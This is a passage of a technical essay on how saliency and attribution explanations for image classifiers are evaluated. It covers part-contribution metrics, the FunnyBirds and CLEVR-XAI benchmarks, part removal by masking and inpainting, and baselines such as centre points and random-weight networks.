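The pull clearly improves the estimates for the eye and for the mouth and nose, but with β = 10 the estimates for the torso and leg are slightly worse than in the baseline. Even the best estimate for the eye is off by 18% of the mean score, so a statement like "the eyes supplied 30% of the score" could be far from the measured value. The small errors for the ear and torso are hard to interpret because, as with the tree, neither version gives the size of the reference contributions.

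Rescaling can also make perfect estimates appear wrong. In the dog photograph, suppose the score is linear and silencing the parts lowers it by exactly the estimated 3, 6 and −1. These drops add up to 8, but the score is 12, so rescaling multiplies each drop by 1.5 and gives references of 4.5, 9 and −1.5. If 12 is also the mean score, the perfect estimates now have an average error of 0.14, because rescaling distributes the score's constant term of 4 among the parts. The explainer also has a constant term, so its estimates can be affected in the same way. Rescaling is also unstable when the drops nearly cancel. If two parts had drops of 5 and −4.5, the references would be 120 and −108 for a score of 12.

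The values of 0.089 for the explainer and 0.013 for the tree are not comparable, because the two studies used different animals and parts, and one of them took absolute values and rescaled the drops. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same network and images, and score them against the drops without rescaling.

Chen and colleagues also use entropy to measure how evenly the explainer spreads credit over the filters. For VGG-16, the average entropy rose from 4.39 to 5.93. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to spreading credit evenly over about 377 of the 512 filters instead of 81. The increase shows that the pull toward an even spread worked as intended, but an even spread is not necessarily correct, and Chen and colleagues note that the measure is not directly related to the ground truth.

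The conference version replaces this measure with one that compares the contributions of individual filters with a reference, which is again gradient times activation. This comparison favours the full method, because the full method pulls its weights towards those same gradients and the baseline does not. The part errors are better evidence because their reference comes from silencing filters.

### Two readings of fitness

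The second metric of Zhang and colleagues, the fitness of contribution distributions, compares each filter's contribution t, computed from the image's own gradients, with the tree's estimate ρ. If ρ has the wrong sign, the metric replaces it with zero. It then divides the smaller of the two absolute values by the larger, by analogy with IoU.

Suppose three filters have true contributions of 4, 2 and −1, and the tree estimates 3, 0 and 0.5. The third estimate has the wrong sign, so it becomes zero:

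| Filter | True contribution | Estimate | Estimate after the sign check | Smaller value | Larger value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The filters can be combined in two ways. Adding up each column and then dividing gives 3/7, or about 0.43, while averaging the three ratios gives 0.75/3, or 0.25. The printed formula shows the fraction for a single filter d and doesn't include a rule for combining filters. Zhang and colleagues describe the metric as an IoU, which suggests dividing the sums. The 2019 version of their paper has the same fraction.

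Dividing the sums and averaging the ratios can give very different fitness values when a method leaves out filters. Suppose a tree node keeps 100 of 500 filters, estimates their contributions perfectly, and those 100 filters account for 90% of the total absolute contribution. Dividing the sums gives a fitness of 0.90, but averaging the ratios gives 0.20, since the other 400 filters each count as zero. Averaging also needs a rule for inactive filters, whose ratio is 0/0. Dividing the sums is better when a few filters account for most of the total absolute contribution.

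Under either reading, the sign check hides how bad a wrong estimate is. If the third estimate were 50 instead of 0.5, it would still become zero and the fitness would stay the same.

### Why the leaves score 1.00

Fitness rises with depth for every network and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table includes two of their four network designs.

| Network | Dataset | 2nd layer | 5th | 10th | 50th | 100th | Leaves |
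|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Animal-Part | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | PASCAL-Part | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | CUB | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet | PASCAL-Part | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet | CUB | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The 1.00 at the leaves is true by construction, because a leaf's weights are the gradients of one training image and the reference for that image uses the same gradients. Much of the rise before the leaves has a similar cause, since deeper nodes cover fewer images and their weights are therefore closer to each image's own gradients. The CUB tree probably improves more slowly because it covers far more images with a similar number of nodes.

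The formula averages over the category's training images, and only those images have their own leaves. The closest leaf to a new photograph belongs to a different image, so the photograph's fitness would normally be below 1. Computing fitness on photographs not used to build the tree would show whether its nodes describe the category or just the training set.

The explanations at the leaves of the tree had perfect fitness but were the worst at separating the animal from other images. On the Animal-Part dataset, VGG-16 classified 96.7% of images correctly, compared with 94.4% for the second layer of its tree and 87.8% for the leaves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the leaves' lower accuracy to the tree's purpose, which is to find patterns common to one category without considering other images. Fitness is also measured only on images of the category, so it cannot show how the network rejects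 an image.

Contribution error can also be small when fitness is low. On CUB, the second layer had an average contribution error of 0.013, but its fitness was between 0.21 and 0.47, depending on the network. One likely reason is that errors on individual filters cancel when the method adds them up. If a tree estimates 5 and 1 for two head filters whose true contributions are 1 and 5, the head's total of 6 is still correct. A small contribution error can therefore support a claim about the whole head, but not a ranking of its filters.

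### Gradients and silenced filters

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts methods for measuring the importance of a network's components into three families: those that change a component and observe the result, those that use gradients, and those that fit a linear model. The reference for contribution error comes from the first family, and the reference for fitness comes from the second. High fitness therefore means that the tree reproduces gradient times activation, but it does not show whether that product predicts the effect of silencing the filter.

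A filter's estimated contribution, its activation times the gradient of the score, may differ from the drop in score when the filter is silenced, because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is 0, so the estimated contribution is 0, yet silencing the filter lowers the score from 1 to 0. The estimate can also be too large. Suppose the score stays at 0 until the activation reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate as the activation. At an activation of 1.1, the score is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated contribution is 1.1, but silencing the filter lowers the score by only 0.1.

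Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe both kinds of failure and propose a measure called conductance. It adds up a filter's effect along a path from a black image to the photograph, so it includes the range in which the score was still changing. They tested each measure on its own ten highest-rated filters in each of 100 ImageNet photographs, switching off the filters one at a time and comparing the drops in the score with the measure's values. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance.

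Gradient times activation clearly does better on this test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test artificially favours it, since silencing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. In another test, they trained a small classifier on only the filters that each measure rated most important for a class. With five filters, its accuracy averaged 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. The better measure thus depends on the test, and a method with a good contribution error may not find the filters that matter most for a category.

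Gradient times activation has no error in some networks. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) proves that when only a linear layer follows the features being explained, gradient times input and occlusion, which sets a feature to zero, are both optimal on three common tests of faithfulness. *ConSim* (2025) cites this result as its reason for choosing gradient times input.

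In the top layer of a ResNet-50, the contribution error is zero for every part, however badly the filters were assigned to parts. The network averages each feature map in that layer and feeds the averages into one linear layer, so silencing a filter lowers the score by exactly its gradient times its activation. The error is informative for AlexNet and VGG-16 because they have several fully connected layers with ReLUs after the last convolution. It is also informative at earlier layers, where Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates were less faithful.

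A part usually has many filters, and their separate effects may not add up. If two head filters are interchangeable, silencing either one leaves the score unchanged, but silencing both can lower it a lot. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested this kind of sum in a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters. When they silenced a random 5% of the filters at once, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.34 with predictions made by adding up the effects of silencing each filter alone.

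Their own method, COAR, silences many random groups of filters and fits a linear model to the results. It reached a correlation of 0.65, but needed 100,000 runs of the network for each image. The filters came from every convolutional layer, so their effects may be closer to additive within the top layer alone. The reference for the contribution error comes from silencing all of a part's filters together, so it includes interactions between them.

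Estimates of this kind can also be tested in practice. Shah and colleagues used COAR to choose 210 filters to silence in a Waterbirds classifier. This raised accuracy on the classifier's worst group of images from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. They needed only 20 training images from each group to choose the filters.

Even the measured drop in score depends on the value that replaces the filter's activation. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a filter to zero gives the later layers a combination of activations that they may never have received in training, rather than removing the filter from the network. Suppose a head filter has an activation of about 5 in every photograph of a bird. Setting it to 0 may lower the score a lot, while setting it to its average of 5 changes almost nothing. The first result shows how much the score depends on the filter, and the second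 shows how much the filter distinguishes this bird from others. An estimate with an error of 0.01 against one of these measured drops can have a much larger error against the other, so a study should state which replacement value it used.

### Wrong part names

Neither metric tests whether the filters assigned to the head respond to heads. If someone swaps the names "head" and "legs" in the dog example, the explanation assigns 3 points to the legs and −1 to the head. Silencing filters 1 and 2 now gives the reference for the "legs", and the drop is still 4. The errors for the two parts swap, so the average error stays the same. Fitness doesn't change either, because it compares individual filters and doesn't use the part names.

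A low error therefore supports the claim that particular filters contributed 3 points. To attribute those points to the head, a researcher needs separate evidence from part annotations, such as part interpretability or location instability. CUB also records which parts are visible in each photograph, so a researcher can check whether the method assigns a large contribution to the forehead when it is hidden. If it does, the "forehead" filters must be responding to something else.

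A researcher can also skip assigning filters to parts and use the annotations in every image instead. To estimate the head's contribution, they can multiply each filter's gradient by its activation in each cell, then add up the products of all filters in the cells that the head's mask covers. *ConEx* (2026) similarly adds up heatmap values within each part for FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five parts. It counts a part as important if the part has at least a set percentage of the heatmap's total. If the head gets 30% when contributions are grouped by the part assigned to each filter, but 12% when they are grouped by mask, many of the "head" filters are probably active outside the head.

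A cell on the head can hold information about the rest of the animal, so adding up the head's cells may not isolate the head's contribution. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* measured this by predicting the attributes of one bird part from features at the location of another. With the vision transformer DINOv3, features from the wing predicted the head's attributes almost as well as features from the head did. Some of this could be because certain heads and wings go together in nature. The paper also repeated the test with a network that received only the pixels of one part, and the wrong part then predicted the attributes much less well. In a network like DINOv3, a contribution of 30% from the head's cells may therefore include evidence from the wings, even if the masks and arithmetic are correct.

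## Testing whether the model uses the part

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue that comparing heatmaps with human masks mainly evaluates the model, and reveals little about the explanation method. Their example is an earlier study in which researchers compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists, found a poor match and concluded that doctors could not rely on the heatmaps. Baniecki and colleagues reply that the network may have been using areas of the X-ray outside those outlines.

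To show how much the network affects where heatmaps fall, the researchers trained one to recognise lung conditions. They then trained two versions of it further, rewarding one for Grad-CAM heatmaps inside the radiologists' outlines and the other for heatmaps outside them. In the table, AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it (0.5 is chance), and the hit rate is the share of heatmaps that peak inside the outline.

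| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | rewarded for inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | rewarded for outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | rewarded for inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | rewarded for outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method was the same throughout, so the hit rates of 0.03 and 0.58 do not measure Grad-CAM alone. However, the experiment does not show that the "inside" network diagnoses patients from the outlined area, because the training rewarded the heatmap directly, and a network can learn to produce a different heatmap while making much the same predictions.

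Baniecki and colleagues therefore propose to test the network and the explanation method as a pair. They fine-tune one copy of the network with the loss

classification loss + α · (heatmap − mask)²,

where the heatmap runs from 0 to 1, the squared difference is summed over pixels, and α is 1. A second copy gets the inverted mask. The robustness score is the difference between the two copies in the share of heatmap mass inside the original mask, so a large value means that training can push the heatmaps around easily. For a Swin transformer explained with SmoothGrad, the difference was 0.174, although the two copies had almost the same AUC (0.724 and 0.723). For a DenseNet explained with plain gradients, it was 0.049. A value near zero is ambiguous. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, had several such values, but Baniecki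 and colleagues report that the fine-tuning worked poorly for it.

They still think human masks are useful for checking the model. A hospital could take the explanation method that has done best in other tests and look for cancer predictions whose heatmaps fall on the background. A mismatch with the mask is a warning about the network, but not necessarily a fault, since the network may have found a useful sign that radiologists overlook. The check works only if the heatmap is faithful, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that nobody can tell just by looking at an odd heatmap whether the explanation or the model failed.

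### The drop in the score

A part annotation cannot show what a model relies on, so a researcher has to change the image and run the model again. The model's reliance on part p is

drop_p = score of the image − score of the image without p,

where both scores are for the class that the model predicted for the original image. The prediction itself need not change. If removing a sparrow's head lowers the sparrow score from 12 to 7 and every other species is still below 7, the head mattered a great deal.

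Removing the part from the image differs more from silencing filters inside the network the deeper those filters are. Wang and Lu replaced the activations at a cue's location with those from a matched image without the cue, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the score in early layers but little in later ones, because the information had by then spread to other locations. Their main tests used backgrounds and accompanying objects, but if parts behave the same way, blanking out the activations at the head's location in a late layer would understate how much the network relies on the head.

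### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of cartoon birds whose parts are easy to remove. A graphics program draws each bird from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The program supplies an exact mask for every part and can redraw the same scene without a given part, such as the beak. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

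A network trained only on complete birds might produce odd outputs for a bird with no beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove zero to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that both complete and incomplete birds fall within the training distribution. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so training counts every species with the remaining parts as equally correct.

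To get a part's importance from a heatmap, they add up the values inside the part's mask, which they first widen slightly to include the edges. They then compare the order of the parts with the order of the measured drops. Suppose a complete bird has a score of 12:

| Part | Score without it | Drop | Rank by drop | Heatmap total | Rank by heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 7 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
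| Wings | 9 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Tail | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Eyes | 11 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation ρ, which compares two rankings, is 0.8 for this bird. Each image scores ½ + ½ρ, so this bird scores 0.9, and the single-deletion score is the average over the test images. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so even 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4.

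Single deletion is one of eight measurements. Some of the others need a list of important parts, which are those with at least a set percentage of the heatmap's total.

| Measurement | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the network identifies the species |
| Background independence | removing a background object lowers the score by less than 5% |
| Controlled synthetic data check | the listed parts include a set that is enough to identify the species |
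| Preservation check | the prediction stays the same when only the listed parts remain |
| Deletion check | the prediction changes when the listed parts are gone |
| Distractibility | the list leaves out parts and objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5% |
| Single deletion | the parts' importance follows the order of the drops |
| Target sensitivity | explanations for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each |

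Hesse and colleagues average the third, fourth and fifth measurements, then average the result with distractibility to get completeness. Distractibility penalises an explanation that lists every part, which would do well on the other three. Correctness is the single-deletion score and contrastivity is target sensitivity. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

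### Which explanations did well

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows five methods that they applied to all three standard networks.

| Method | Correctness: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Overall: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
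| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did best on average. Grad-CAM was just ahead of it on VGG-16 but well behind on the vision transformer, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. An LRP method designed for transformers reached 0.86 on ViT-B/16. Retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.039, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.86 is not meaningful.

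BagNet, a network that examines small patches separately and adds up their evidence, had the highest overall score, 0.90. A heatmap describes such a network well because the network's calculation is close to a sum over locations. LIME and attention rollout have low overall scores because they cannot produce some of the required values, and the missing results count as zero.

Correctness was generally the weakest of the three dimensions. Most explanations found the parts that mattered but did not put them in the right order. Even the best correctness score in the table, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

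### ProtoPNet's score changes

ProtoPNet had a correctness of only 0.24 and an overall score of 0.48. That correctness score implies an average correlation of −0.52, so the parts given the most credit tended to matter least. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced most of this to an error in the published code. Fixing the error raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56.

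They also questioned how the benchmark turns prototypes into part scores. It draws a box around each prototype's match and fills the whole box with one value. In one of their examples, the box covered nearly the entire bird, and the eyes received a score of 333 although the underlying similarity map gave them 0. Opłatek and colleagues add up the similarity maps instead:

| ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds | As published | Code fixed, boxes | Code fixed, similarity maps |
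|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Scores on the three completeness checks fall because the boxes had credited too many parts. The correctness score of 0.83 is higher than any of the original 24 combinations achieved, and the overall score, averaged as before, rises from 0.48 to 0.74. The benchmark is still used for prototype networks, for instance in *ProtoQuant* (2026), so anyone who copies ProtoPNet's scores from the 2023 paper should correct them first.

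A good correctness score does not show that the individual prototypes are meaningful. Hesse and colleagues separately checked 1,000 matches, and the matched patch in the test image touched the same kind of part as the prototype's own patch in only 510 of them. About 26% of the matched patches touched no part of the bird.

### Letting a question choose the object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, leave the images unchanged and vary the task. Each computer-generated image shows 3 to 10 simple shapes on a grey surface, and the network has to answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere's mask is then the reference for the heatmap. If the question is about the cube next to it, the cube's mask is the reference instead. The dataset has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that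 are more complex.

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored its heatmaps by the share of their mass on the object and by rank accuracy. For an object that covers K pixels, rank accuracy takes the K highest-valued pixels in the heatmap and counts how many lie on the object. The table covers only the simple questions that the network answered correctly and leaves out three methods.

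| Method | Share of mass | Rank accuracy | Share of mass, colour questions | Share of mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
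| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM comes last here, although it did very well on VGG-16 in FunnyBirds. Its coarse grid is probably one reason, since its rank accuracy rises to 0.55 when the target object is large. The scores also depend on the settings, and Arras and colleagues used the variant of each method that scored best on these questions. Integrated Gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 with the black starting image its inventors used.

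The reference in CLEVR-XAI is based on the assumption that the network uses the object that holds the answer, but a network could in principle work out an object's shape from its shadow. Arras and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, and the results hardly changed. Some relevance on other objects may also be legitimate, because the network has to rule them out before it can identify the right one. FunnyBirds measures what the network relies on but needs specially trained networks. CLEVR-XAI can use an unmodified network and unmodified images, but what the network relies on has to be inferred from its correct answers. CLEVR-XAI also covers only whole objects, although questions such as "What colour is the beak?" could extend the design to parts.

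### Holes in photographs

A photograph cannot be re-rendered without the beak, so the researcher has to replace the beak with something else. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) notes that blurring, noise and a constant colour all introduce new evidence that a classifier can use. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues studied the biases caused by blacking out pixels. They recommend vision transformers for this kind of test because these models can run with some image patches left out.

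Part of any drop may be the network's reaction to an unfamiliar image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, brought the FunnyBirds approach to ImageNet by fine-tuning networks on photographs, half of which had one random square patch blanked out. Before fine-tuning, deleting the most damaging patch reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%, a drop of 34 points. After fine-tuning, it reduced accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%, a drop of 23 points. Once the network had become used to blank patches, the drop was about a third smaller, though the network may also have learned to use other regions when one is missing.

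The same problem affects part removal on CUB. In *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), masking the bird part that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced one classifier's accuracy by 12.36 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from damage to the image rather than the loss of the part.

Blacking out a flamingo's neck along the edge of its mask leaves another clue, because the black shape still looks like a flamingo's neck. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed area alone can reveal the class and distort an evaluation considerably. The problem is worst when the researcher retrains the network on the masked images, because the network can then learn which shapes go with which classes. The random squares in the ImageNet study avoid this problem, but they don't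 follow the outlines of parts, so one square may cover half a head and some sky.

Covering the part with a rectangle hides its outline but also its neighbours. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of sunglasses, where a larger mask could cover the nose and ears the researcher wanted to keep. A rectangle may also look like an object the network can recognise, such as a crate. The paper compares ordinary object masks with "broken" ones, whose shape carries little information, to find out how much the outline matters.

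### When the head or the wing is enough

Even removing a part perfectly can mislead if the network can use another part in its place. Suppose a classifier adds 8 points to a species' score if it detects that species' head or wing, with no extra points for both. The tail adds 0.5 and everything else adds 1.5.

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| head, wing, tail | 10 |
| wing, tail | 10 |
| head, tail | 10 |
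| head, wing | 9.5 |
| head | 9.5 |
| wing | 9.5 |
| tail | 2 |
| none of the three | 1.5 |

Removing the head or the wing alone does not change the score, but removing both lowers it by 8 points. Removing the tail alone lowers it by 0.5 points, so the tail would rank as the most important part if parts were removed only one at a time.

Suppose an explanation credits each part with its Shapley value, which is the part's average effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The head gets 4 points, the wing 4 and the tail 0.5. These values are a sensible summary of the table, but they rank the parts in the opposite order to the single drops. The correlation is −1, and the single-deletion score is 0, the worst possible. An explanation that credited only the tail would score 1.

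The preservation and deletion checks handle this case better. An explanation that lists only the head passes the preservation check, because the head is enough, but fails the deletion check, because the model can still use the wing. An explanation that lists both parts passes both checks. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* distinguishes the smallest sufficient region from the smallest destroying region. Here the smallest sufficient region is either the head or the wing, and the smallest destroying region is the two together. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), an explanation is complete only if it meets both the preservation and deletion conditions.

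Such cases are common in ordinary classifiers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the network's confidence when the rest of the image is blank or heavily blurred. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched for these sets in 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 49 patches, and in about 30% of the images found at least two sets that shared no more than one patch. Rathore and Tadepalli apply the same 90% rule to patches of similar colour instead of a grid, and collect as many sufficient sets as they can find for each photograph. These searches hide most of the picture, so they are more prone to the problem of unfamiliar images than tests that remove a single part.

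FunnyBirds also has redundant parts. It uses only 50 of 2,592 possible combinations, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species. The controlled synthetic data check allows for this by accepting any sufficient set of parts, but single deletion treats each part as if the network processed it independently. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks generally don't work this way. Some low correctness scores may therefore come from errors in the reference rather than in the explanations.

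Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that can replace each other, so parts also need to be removed in combination. An object with five parts has 32 combinations, which is manageable. The 15 parts in CUB have 32,768, so a researcher might test only the 105 pairs. If removing both parts of a pair lowers the model's score by much more than the sum of the two single drops, those parts can replace each other.

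### Erasing real parts

Inpainting software fills a hole in a photograph with plausible content, so it can remove a part without leaving a visible outline. Badisa and Channappayya (2024) used it in *Inpainting the Gaps* to apply FunnyBirds-style tests to PartImageNet. They erased the annotated parts one at a time and in combination, making up to 32 versions of each photograph, and tested explanations of four vision transformers. The inpainted photographs were closer to the originals than photographs with masked parts were, according to a statistical measure of distance between datasets.

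Badisa and Channappayya tried six inpainting programs and chose MI-GAN, which tends to fill the hole with background. Two of the others, LaMa and ZITS, drew the missing part again. A researcher who used one of these without checking the images would find that removing the head has no effect, when the head is in fact still in the picture.

The Generic Attribution method had the best single-deletion score on three of the four transformers. It scored 71% on the standard ViT-Base, 70% on the standard ViT-Large and 86% on a transformer trained with a method called DINO. The first two scores are equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. Class activation mapping always came last. Among the other methods, scores differed less from one method to another than they did for the same method between the DINO transformer and the standard ones. This again supports the view that such scores depend on the combination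 of model and method.

Badisa and Channappayya got a less encouraging result. They erased parts in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and averaged the model's accuracy over the steps. For Generic Attribution on ViT-Base, accuracy averaged 23.5% with the most important parts erased first and 26.0% with the least important first, so the order made little difference. For the raw attention map of ViT-Large, accuracy was slightly higher when the most important parts were erased first (24.1% against 23.9%). The explanations may have ranked the parts badly, or the model may have been able to use one part in place of another.

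More recent inpainting work mostly erases things other than annotated parts. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-to-image diffusion model to repaint the patches that a heatmap ranks highest so that they fit the classifier's second choice of class. It repaints at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often just adds another object. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) replaced seals with ice in 44 photographs. In 36 cases the seal detector then found nothing. In some photographs, erasing one seal made the detector more confident about another.

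An inpainting model also tends to fill holes in characteristic ways, and it may alter pixels outside the hole. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes whole objects from scenes, addresses this by repeating its entire evaluation of 19 vision-language models with a second inpainting program of a very different design. The vision-language models still showed the same main tendencies, such as relying heavily on large and central objects. Wang and Lu discard any pair of images in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. Both precautions would suit the removal of parts, where a small error in the filled area can be as large as the part itself.

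## Controls, baselines and reporting

A location score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a procedure that ignores the classifier can also score well. In the pointing game, which counts how often a heatmap's peak lies on the target object, always pointing at the image centre scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the game, reports that layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one of its networks, slightly below this baseline.

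### Five baselines

Each baseline measures a different way to score well without explaining the prediction:

- A random location shows how often chance alone hits the part.
- The image centre shows how much a method gains because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.
- A mask of the whole object gives the score for finding the bird without telling its parts apart.
- An edge detector gives the score for following outlines and texture.
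- The same explanation method on a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the method and the network's design instead of from training.

The baselines need the same enlargement, threshold and tolerance as the explanation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* accepts peaks up to 15 pixels outside the object, to be fair to coarse heatmaps. That margin matters little for a whole bird, but it turns a part 20 pixels wide into a target 50 pixels wide, with more than six times the area. A random point benefits from the larger target as much as a heatmap does.

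The pointing game is easy when one large object fills the photograph, so the same paper also reports results for difficult images, where the target category covers less than a quarter of the image and another category is present. The image centre scores only 42.6% on these. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the comparison with new code. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM beat the centre by 17 points on all images and by 32 on the difficult ones. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the pixels, scored 67.5%, slightly below the centre, whereas the 2016 paper's own implementation had scored 75.5%, above the centre.

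The birds in CUB-200-2011 are mostly near the centre too. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the journal version of the study by Choe and colleagues, compares heatmaps with a blurred spot in the middle of each image. On CUB, the spot had an average precision of 55.9 out of 100, and class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, had 70.8. When the researchers picked the training settings at random, CAM scored 45.0 and the spot 54.4 on a measure that compares bounding boxes.

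### Large parts and tight crops

Suppose a bird fills 15% of a photograph, its torso 10% and its head 2%, and cropping the photograph to a quarter of its area keeps the whole bird. The table gives the chance that a random point hits each part. These numbers also equal the IoU between each part and a mask of the whole image or the whole bird.

| Baseline | Head, full photograph | Head, cropped | Torso, full photograph | Torso, cropped |
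|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Anywhere on the bird | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An explanation that marks the whole bird gets an IoU of 0.67 with the torso, so a score of 0.60 for the torso is no evidence that the explanation singles it out. For the head, 0.60 would be far above both baselines. Cropping raises the baseline in the first row but not the whole-object baseline in the second, so the whole-object baseline is more useful for comparing studies that crop differently.

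### Networks with random weights

An untrained network can locate birds surprisingly well. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all the feature maps in a network's last layer, marked the cells above the average and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with the same networks before training, and also tried CAM. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on CUB.

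| Method and network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Summed feature maps, ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Summed feature maps, vision transformer | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

A box around the entire image is correct in 19.1% of cases. Training the ResNet-50 raised the score of the summed feature maps by only 3 points, compared with 24 for CAM. Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so the ReLUs set more of the background activations to zero. Consistent with this, replacing the ReLUs with sigmoids, which never output zero, lowered the untrained network's score from 41.8% to 22.6%.

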